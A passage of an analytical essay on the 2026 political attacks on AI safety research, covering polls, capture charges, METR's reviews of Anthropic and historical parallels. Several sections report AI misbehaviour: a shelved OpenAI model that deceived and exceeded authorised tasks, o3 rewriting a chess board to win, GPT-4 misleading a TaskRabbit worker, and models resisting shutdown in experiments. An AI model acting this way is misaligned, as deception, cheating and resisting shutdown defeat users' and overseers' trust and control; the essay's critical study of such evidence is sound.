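The parties differ by 7 points on the first question, much of which could be sampling error. They differ by 24 points on the second and by 68 on the third, which names Trump. It is easy to favour safety in general, so the second question is probably the best measure of how partisan views of the risk itself have become. Even on the third, 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure, which suggests that many had not yet decided to follow the president on AI.

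Polls differed on which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two thirds of voters wanted regulation. In early October, an AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In that poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

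Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, provides the most useful comparison over time. It found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. It also found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The administration had not persuaded most people that the danger was a hoax. But Coxon's warning and the attacks on it came within a week of each other, so the polls cannot separate their effects. The attacks may have prevented a larger rise in concern, especially among Republicans.

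### Trust in the researchers

Someone may fear AI and still think, as Greenwood does, that the best-known safety researchers are the wrong people to deal with it. The main results of the September and October polls concern the technology, the president and the companies, not trust in the researchers.

The nearest substitute is a Quinnipiac poll, which found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of that distrust may extend to safety researchers, many of whom work for those companies. The distrust may also have helped Coxon, who had given up money to leave his employer. Respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent), which means that much of the public's fear is about a problem that the field's founders did not put first.

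Effective altruism may be less unpopular than the administration assumed. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, cites a finding in *The Economist* that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support them. However, Singer helped start the movement, and people who choose to learn about it are more likely than others to approve of it. He also quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", apparently on the assumption that most readers would know nothing else about them.

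The attacks therefore failed to reduce belief in the risk, but they may have made people who already supported Trump trust the researchers less. To find out, pollsters would need to ask the same people about safety researchers before and after they saw the attacks, with and without the words "effective altruism".

### The president changes his tone

By October the administration's position was shifting. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Most voters still thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October and reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In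 early November Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

The bad polls and the approaching midterm elections probably contributed to this shift, though the summer's cyberattacks had also given the government reasons to act. The shift was limited, however. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He also chose the head of national intelligence to lead the task force, continuing the move from safety to security that had begun when the institutes were renamed. This approach allows the government to take the danger more seriously without crediting the researchers who warned of it.

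Public funding indicates institutional standing better than the president's remarks do. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. A draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would give its successor $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The draft shows that AI safety still had support in both parties, but it commits no money until Congress passes it and appropriates the funds.

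## The charge that AI safety serves the AI companies

Trump's allies say that AI safety researchers want to hold American companies back. Other critics say that the researchers serve those companies, and David Sacks has made both accusations. The charge of serving the companies may mean that warnings about AI advertise it, distract from its present harms or lead to rules that shut out rivals. It may also mean that researchers with a financial stake in the companies cannot judge them fairly. Each claim needs different evidence, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

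### Hype, distraction, capture and dependence

Some critics call the warnings hype because describing an AI as capable of killing everyone also makes it sound capable of ordinary business tasks, such as accounting. Jim Stewartson, one of the left-wing critics active in September's political campaign, sees fear of AI this way. The timing of the warnings can also look suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Internal marketing plans would be good evidence of hype, as would warnings that regularly grew louder before a company raised money.

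Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people use vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not measure what lawmakers spend their time on or what funders pay for.

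Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. Sacks has accused Anthropic of it since at least 2025. The best evidence would be in the text of the rules, such as costs that only a large company could bear or clauses that override stricter state laws.

The charge of dependence doesn't require a plot or dishonesty, because researchers may sincerely reach conclusions that suit whoever pays them. There is good evidence of this in medicine, where *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Comparing AI safety papers by funding source in the same way would be more useful than any argument about motives. The comparison would have to look for bias in both directions, because a safety team's budget depends on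 the danger seeming serious, while its employer needs the latest model to seem safe enough to sell.

### Alexander's three replies

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander called the charges of hype, distraction and capture "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are examples, though Hinton had spent ten years at Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, so owning an AI company does not always lead people to talk about doom. Others gave up or risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

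Alexander also shows that some company leaders had these fears before they had companies. In October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, Amodei debated the danger at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI developers to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 proposals are close to Hedley's, so he is unlikely to have invented them to sell shares.

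Alexander's last reply is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings brought the companies trouble in September, including a lawsuit and the president's anger, but they evidently did not frighten off many customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Companies also sometimes do foolish things, so Alexander's reply is a reason to doubt a plot but does not rule one out.

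### What the 1,580 researchers said

Alexander's broadest evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. They questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Alexander, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. He also reports that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

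If more than half answered 10 per cent or higher, the median was at least 10 per cent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers give a median of 5 per cent for the 2023 survey. That survey asked about the danger in four ways, and one question produced 10 per cent. Researchers may have become more worried by 2024, or Alexander may have quoted the result of the question that tends to produce the highest answers. His figure also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

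In another survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. Both surveys' results can be true despite the apparent conflict, since a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation or job losses.

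The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond the companies' employees. They do not establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", because the figures Alexander quotes combine the answers of company employees and academics. He would have to compare the two groups to support that claim.

### What sincerity does not settle

Alexander's replies work best against the charge that warnings about AI are hype, because they show that many people who give these warnings believe them. They work less well against the charge that the warnings are a distraction, since a sincere warning can take up as much attention as a cynical one.

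They also leave much of the capture charge unanswered. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers in the American South both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers sold more when the shops were shut. A chief executive can have both kinds of motive, so someone who has feared AI since 2013 may still propose the version of a law that is easiest for his own company to follow. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks Amodei should have less power over how AI develops.

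Alexander does not address safety researchers' dependence on the companies. Academics can say that AI in general is dangerous, but they cannot inspect an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring. Those who can are mostly employees with shares or outsiders the company has let in. Kokotajlo's case is evidence of sincerity, as Alexander says, but it also shows that OpenAI had made it expensive for departing employees to speak freely. Those who signed its non-disparagement agreement may have had doubts that the public never heard.

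### Effective altruism and Anthropic's shares

Williams (2026) applies the charge of dependence to the whole effective altruism movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Unlike Sacks, Williams wants the industry stopped, but he thinks effective altruists cannot do it.

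The companies and donors have documented many of the financial ties themselves. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round, of $124 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz had also invested. Both were early donors to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. The personal ties are older. When Open Philanthropy published its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

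Money may soon flow the other way. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. If effective altruist charities expect some of that money, they have a reason to want the share price to stay high. The price could easily halve if a government stopped Anthropic from training new models.

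These ties show a conflict of interest, but not that it has changed anyone's judgement. Tallinn signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, although he had invested in a company that trained them. People in AI safety circles also criticise Anthropic harshly. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He complained, for example, that Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough.

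Amodei's answer to Calvin also serves as a reply to Williams. He accepted that some of the examples were mistakes and defended the change to the promise as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices that cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

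Their disagreement depends on what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the theory that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by behaving responsibly, and that it has far more influence if it is among the leaders. If he is right, commercial success is part of the safety plan. But the theory can also justify almost anything that helps Anthropic grow. Anthropic's costly choices are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its profitable ones, which a cynical company would also make.

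### The lawsuit over calls for a slowdown

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers' theory makes economic sense. Each company spends enormous sums on new models partly because the others do. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind, and customers would pay the same fee for a product that improved more slowly. The companies therefore have a commercial motive to slow down that is unrelated to advertising. However, a voluntary slowdown would also help any rival that refused to join, including the Chinese laboratories, so the companies would need either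 a very long lead or a law that bound everyone.

To win such a case in an American court, the plaintiffs would need facts that point to an actual agreement. Similar public statements are not enough, because competitors often act alike without agreeing to. Courts also generally protect companies that ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt rivals. The suit could therefore fail even if the charge of capture were true. The suit would be most informative if a court ordered the companies to hand over internal messages about why they wanted a slowdown.

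Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would let the companies discuss a dangerous model without giving them general permission to hold back products together.

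### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

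This counts against the charge of hype. A company might attract customers by calling its model dangerously powerful, but reporting that the model deceives people and exceeds its instructions makes it sound defective. The decision also shows that a company's own safety staff can affect a release, which would be surprising if the most cynical version of the dependence charge were true.

But a model that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a company unconcerned about human extinction might also have shelved it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have done the company little harm. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose only flaw was a danger they could not see.

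### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the evaluation group that the president's allies attacked in September, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but it relied on evidence from outside the report and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

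The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing.

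A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these could not legally audit a client, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

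The October review shows that METR is not too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it. METR's agreement that the risk was low deserves more caution, because friendship or a wish to keep access would be most likely to affect its judgement there. The complaint about authority still stands, since METR could call the report inadequate but could not make Anthropic act on that criticism.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of what it found. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because the assessment was about how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. But readers cannot tell whether a hidden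 passage was valuable to rivals or just embarrassing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that who does the checking is only part of the difficulty. Companies seldom make precise claims about safety that an auditor could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. An auditor with no ties to Anthropic would face the same problem, so independent auditing would also require published evidence that other researchers could examine.

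### Amodei's November proposals

In September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that critics accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. Two months later, he set out more detailed plans in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause.

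Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception outside Anthropic. Some AI safety writers also objected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's business depends on that assumption.

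Sacks had a better case against an earlier bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system and would eventually catch much smaller companies. A rough estimate supports him. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the training takes:

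10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours on one chip

At $2 an hour for each chip, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If obeying the law then cost $5 million a year, the start-up would spend more than a third as much on compliance each year as it had on training, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue. Lawmakers can avoid this disparity by exempting smaller firms. California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

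The leaked bill would also have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was better than no bill. The override is the strongest evidence for capture, because it would have replaced some state rules with weaker federal ones. The November version seems to have dropped the override. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes that version as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to be stricter.

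The waiting period would burden Anthropic more than the paperwork would. If the company built a much stronger model twice a year, it could not use its best model to develop the next one for 120 to 180 days of that year. It could still sell the model to customers, so it would mainly lose research time rather than immediate income. According to Parekh, Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the rule, which at that pace would apply for only 28 days a year.

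How much this would hurt Anthropic depends on who else has to wait. If the law bound every American company, Anthropic would keep much of its lead over them. But Chinese laboratories could gain up to 90 days on Anthropic with each new model. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow those laboratories and also protect Anthropic's position.

Saunders reports that in September Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic's 14-day rule and its decision to let in evaluators partly meet that challenge. Anthropic has not adopted the full 60-to-90-day wait alone, but this is weak evidence of bad faith, since a company that waited by itself would lose its lead.

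## How the routes to discredit differ between the two fields

By late 2026 critics had tied AI safety research to eugenics, effective altruism, the American left and the companies that build AI. The history of behavioural genetics supports only some of the assumptions behind the forecast that AI safety will lose its standing the same way, with respectable scientists keeping their distance, funders following them, and the field spending decades recovering.

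### The argument from precedent

The argument has three premises:

1. Association with eugenics cost behavioural genetics its standing.
2. AI safety research has similar associations.
3. Similar associations lead to a similar loss of standing.

If all three are true, AI safety research will lose its standing however good its findings are.

The first premise is only partly true. Behavioural genetics was not an organised field until about 1960, so eugenics could not have discredited it before then. Research on human heredity did suffer in the 1930s, when it almost stopped in the United States and the Soviet state closed its main institute. But it advanced in Britain under the same stigma. Genetics as a whole also prospered, although Aylward and colleagues say it developed alongside eugenics and stayed associated with it through the 1940s and beyond. Ramsden quotes a geneticist who in 1958 described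 eugenics as the "wicked stepmother" in the story of human genetics, an embarrassment the field had outlived. According to Distillations, revulsion at Nazi science halted research on inherited differences only temporarily.

Behavioural geneticists lost most of their credibility after 1969, in a dispute over what living colleagues were saying about race. Panofsky told UCLA Luskin in 2014 that they had still had productive careers. He also knew of no education or child welfare policy that used their findings. Most of them could accept that, because their work did not depend on governments acting on it. AI safety researchers want governments and companies to change what they do, so losing influence over policy would hurt them much more, even if conferences kept accepting their papers.

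Behavioural genetics and AI safety both had founders and early funders with unpopular views. But American states and Nazi Germany also passed sterilisation laws based on claims about heredity, and AI safety research has nothing like that in its past.

The third premise is the weakest. Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher were committed eugenicists, yet this did little damage to the reputation of statistics. A bad reputation can also improve. Muehlhauser summarises Steven Teles's history of conservative lawyers in the United States. In the 1960s, many young lawyers saw conservative causes as morally inferior to those of the left. Conservative law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s, and Teles credits its debates and contacts with reducing the stigma in elite institutions. Similar associations can therefore end in disgrace, recovery or no damage, depending on other differences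 between the fields.

| | Research on heredity and behaviour | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Was the ideology its purpose? | Eugenics was, for Galton and Davenport | Eugenics was not, but effective altruism's aims are close to the field's |
| Did governments use its claims to injure people? | Yes, by sterilising them | No |
| How good is the evidence? | Very poor before 1939, much better now | Uneven, and thinnest on the chance of extinction |
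| Could one patron close the work? | One office, but not the field | One institute, but no longer the field |
| Did a new name help? | Yes, in British human genetics | Britain's renamed institute still funds alignment research |
| Did rivals gain from the stigma? | Demographers did | No clear gain so far |
| Can outsiders take up the question? | Yes, with large DNA databases | Yes, but seldom with unreleased models |
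| Can events vindicate it? | Hardly | Yes, though the clearest proof would be a disaster |

### Purpose and injury

Galton studied heredity because of eugenics, and Davenport's office existed to support eugenic policy. The founders of AI safety research associated with transhumanists, but they did not start the research in order to breed better people.

Effective altruism is a closer match to eugenics, because it gave AI safety a purpose as well as money. But that purpose, preventing great harm, is not disgraceful in itself. The movement's reputation has suffered mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and some members' opinions, which give people much less reason to shun the research than forced sterilisation did.

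The stigma of eugenics probably lasted mainly because anyone who used the word after the war had to answer for hundreds of thousands of forced sterilisations. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is filters and training methods that work badly for speakers of African American English, but these are faults in method that researchers can correct without giving up their aim. Worse could still happen if a government used techniques for controlling AI to build obedient weapons or silence its critics. The people who developed those techniques would then have to say how far they were responsible.

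### How ape-language research collapsed

Weak evidence can ruin a field that has no ideology attached to it. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute describe one such collapse as a warning to fellow AI safety researchers.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her sign language. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Other researchers reported similar feats, but they mostly collected impressive examples and did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he went through the recordings and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was just a repeated demand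 for an orange. After Terrace published his findings, funders abandoned the research.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most of the papers came from a small, tight-knit group of authors who expected very powerful AI soon, and as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main ones had passed peer review. One much-repeated story is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accepted as good evidence. But the study also counted as cheating some unexpected moves that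 could have been mistakes.

They also suggest a useful control for experiments in which researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it resists being switched off. The control would give the model the same kind of conflict over something harmless, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If the model wavered just as often, the first result would be evidence of confusion about instructions rather than a drive to survive.

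Faults like these are dangerous to a disliked field because they give hostile critics something true to say. Leon Kamin had political reasons to read Cyril Burt closely, and he found real errors. But AI researchers can correct mistakes faster than the ape researchers could. Raising a chimpanzee takes years, while anyone with access to a model can rerun an experiment with different wording in an afternoon. Summerfield and colleagues praise the field for releasing its data and code, which makes rerunning experiments easier. Their criticisms apply to studies published by mid-2025, and the models have changed a great deal since.

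### How much a scandal spreads

The Burt affair harmed honest twin researchers, but nobody measured by how much. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) measured this kind of damage in biomedicine, where journals retract papers that turn out to be wrong or fraudulent. They used a database's automatic similarity measure to find about 60,000 papers on subjects closely related to those of 1,104 retracted papers. They then compared these related papers, before and after each retraction, with some 110,000 others from the same journals and years.

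Azoulay and colleagues found that the retracted papers lost 69 per cent of their citations. Related, unretracted papers lost about 6 per cent, and the loss grew over the years. They also found that fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and that NIH funding for those fields fell even more sharply.

Azoulay and colleagues looked separately at retracted papers whose results were worthless as a basis for further work. Related papers lost 7.8 per cent of their citations if the retraction was due to deception, but none on average if it was due to an honest mistake. Scientists who cared only about the failed result should have reacted about equally to both. Academics penalised the related papers, but scientists in companies hardly did. Azoulay and colleagues think academics were partly protecting their own reputations, while companies cared more about whether a line of research might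 lead to a product.

Another possible explanation is that fraud in one laboratory is a sign of undetected fraud in others, in which case some caution about the whole field is sensible. Azoulay and colleagues could not completely separate the two explanations. But the South Korean cloning scandal shows that avoidance can go too far. After journals retracted Woo-Suk Hwang's work on human stem cells, his government cut investment in the area for five years, and scientists elsewhere dropped everything connected with him. In 2007 a Harvard team found that some of his lesser results were useful.

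Stigma also spreads from one of a scientist's papers to the others. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that a retraction reduced citations to the same scientist's earlier, sound papers by about 10 per cent.

These losses are real but far smaller than the argument from precedent predicts. A 6 per cent fall would not show in AI safety, where the number of conference papers kept growing fast after FTX failed. Bankman-Fried also committed his fraud in a cryptocurrency business, not a study. A faked result in a well-known safety paper would probably do more damage, especially while the field is growing. In the biomedical data, the fields with the most recent work lost 14.4 per cent of their citations after a retraction, compared with 3.4 per cent in the others. None of these figures measures public trust, which may fall for reasons that don't affect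 citations.

### One patron or many

The Carnegie Institution could close the Eugenics Record Office in a single year because it paid for nearly everything there. Oxford could likewise close Nick Bostrom's institute, but by 2024 AI safety researchers worked in so many other places that the field kept growing. If stigma drove away the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, independent groups would still suffer, because they have fewer other sources of funding than the safety teams inside companies.

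Muehlhauser's cases suggest that the type of patron matters as well as the number. The environmental movement grew through many small donors, so no single donor could stop it. Free-market economists relied on fewer, richer backers, but their ideas also served big business, which had good reason to keep funding them. AI safety researchers have also had a few rich backers, but they often recommend rules that would cost the AI industry money.

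Conservative lawyers had a similar problem in the 1970s. Their first public-interest law firms depended on local businessmen, who abandoned their principles whenever government help suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz told donors that the movement had to depend less on business, and many of them changed what they funded. AI safety, by contrast, has been moving from dependence on foundations towards dependence on the companies it may need to criticise.

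### New names and missing words

Lionel Penrose's renamings worked because his department had already stopped doing eugenics, whereas Frederick Osborn renamed his society to protect its old aims. Ramsden, using Goffman's terms, describes Osborn's approach as a mix of disclosing past mistakes and concealing present goals.

Few AI safety researchers need to call themselves effective altruists. But if they drop the label while keeping funding from effective altruists and friends among them, critics can expose those ties later, so disclosing them is safer.

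*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) provides the best evidence on what scientists do under political attack. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled. Republicans called the list a mistake and asked NIH to ignore it. NIH reviewed every grant on the list anyway, defended them all and cancelled none.

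Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51 per cent) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH staff often recommended such changes. Another 17 per cent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and 7 per cent had redesigned studies to make them less controversial. Four people had changed jobs because of the affair, and one of them had left academic research. About a tenth felt proud to have been on the list and more determined to finish their work, but they censored themselves too.

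Those who replied may have been more upset than those who didn't. If none of the 80 who didn't reply changed anything, 42 of the 162, or 26 per cent, would have removed words, and about 12 per cent would have dropped or redesigned studies. But some of those 80 may have been the most frightened, since three people refused to take part because they thought someone might subpoena their answers. Kempner had no comparison group and relied on people's memories, so she could not prove that the attack caused the changes.

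Her study still undermines the common practice of using grants to judge whether a field has survived an attack, since anyone looking only at grants would have concluded that nothing had happened. Grants could also be misleading about AI safety after the attacks of September 2026. American academics who depend on federal grants now have a reason to write "security" or "reliability" where they used to write "safety", and to put off studies of extinction. Researchers with private donors are under less pressure. If many people change their wording, counts of safety papers like those in *Whose Safety?* will fall even where the work continues, and no count will show which studies were put off.

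### Rivals and outsiders

The stigma of eugenics helped demographers claim the study of population for themselves. Ramsden quotes the historian Diane Paul, who calls the word "eugenics" an effective "weapon in a war over social policy".

AI ethics researchers are the obvious rivals of AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted 6,442 papers by vocabulary and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Just 5 per cent of the papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to about 90 per cent, so much of the collaboration between the two fields depends on a small number of people.

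These figures overstate the separation, since 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also describe a real disagreement behind it. Ethics researchers call safety work a distraction, and safety researchers reply that ethics researchers' calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

Ethics researchers appear to have gained little from the attacks on safety. When the British and American governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, they also moved away from work on bias, which ethics researchers study. Foundations were ready to support the demographers, but an administration that dislikes both safety and ethics research is unlikely to move money from one to the other.

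Outsiders can help a stigmatised field by showing whether it deserves its reputation. Behavioural geneticists benefited when economists began working with huge DNA databases. AI safety has avoided Price's reputation trap so far because nearly all of its conference papers appear at general machine learning conferences, where people with no ties to its founders can read and criticise them. But outsiders usually cannot study the most advanced models before release. The AI researcher David Krueger told the magazine Transformer that many of his colleagues feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. The magazine adds that some company employees have little more access than academics, so these colleagues may overestimate the advantage of working in industry.

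### Can events settle the matter?

Researchers in behavioural genetics regained credit slowly, as larger samples gave results that other people could repeat. No single event could have vindicated the field. Events can confirm some of AI safety researchers' predictions much faster. After the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, people had less reason to laugh at the idea of AI systems exceeding their instructions.

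However, being right about a danger does not always restore the reputation of the people who warned about it. President Trump moved towards guardrails in the autumn without crediting safety researchers. If precautions prevent a disaster, critics will say it was never coming, and researchers will have trouble proving otherwise. The problem is worse when a warning includes a date. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, many people will remember Jacob Coxon's warning as a failed prophecy, although he wrote only that AI developers believed a catastrophe could happen by then.

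The way AI safety researchers have sought influence also leaves them more exposed to discredit than behavioural geneticists. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they worked for years mainly in private with company executives and policymakers, and deliberately left the public out. Many of them depend on a company for their salaries and for permission to publish, whereas twin researchers never depended on the twins for either. A scandal at one company could therefore discredit its safety team and the outside evaluators it had let in, and the researchers would have few public supporters to defend them.

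### When it makes sense to discount what experts say

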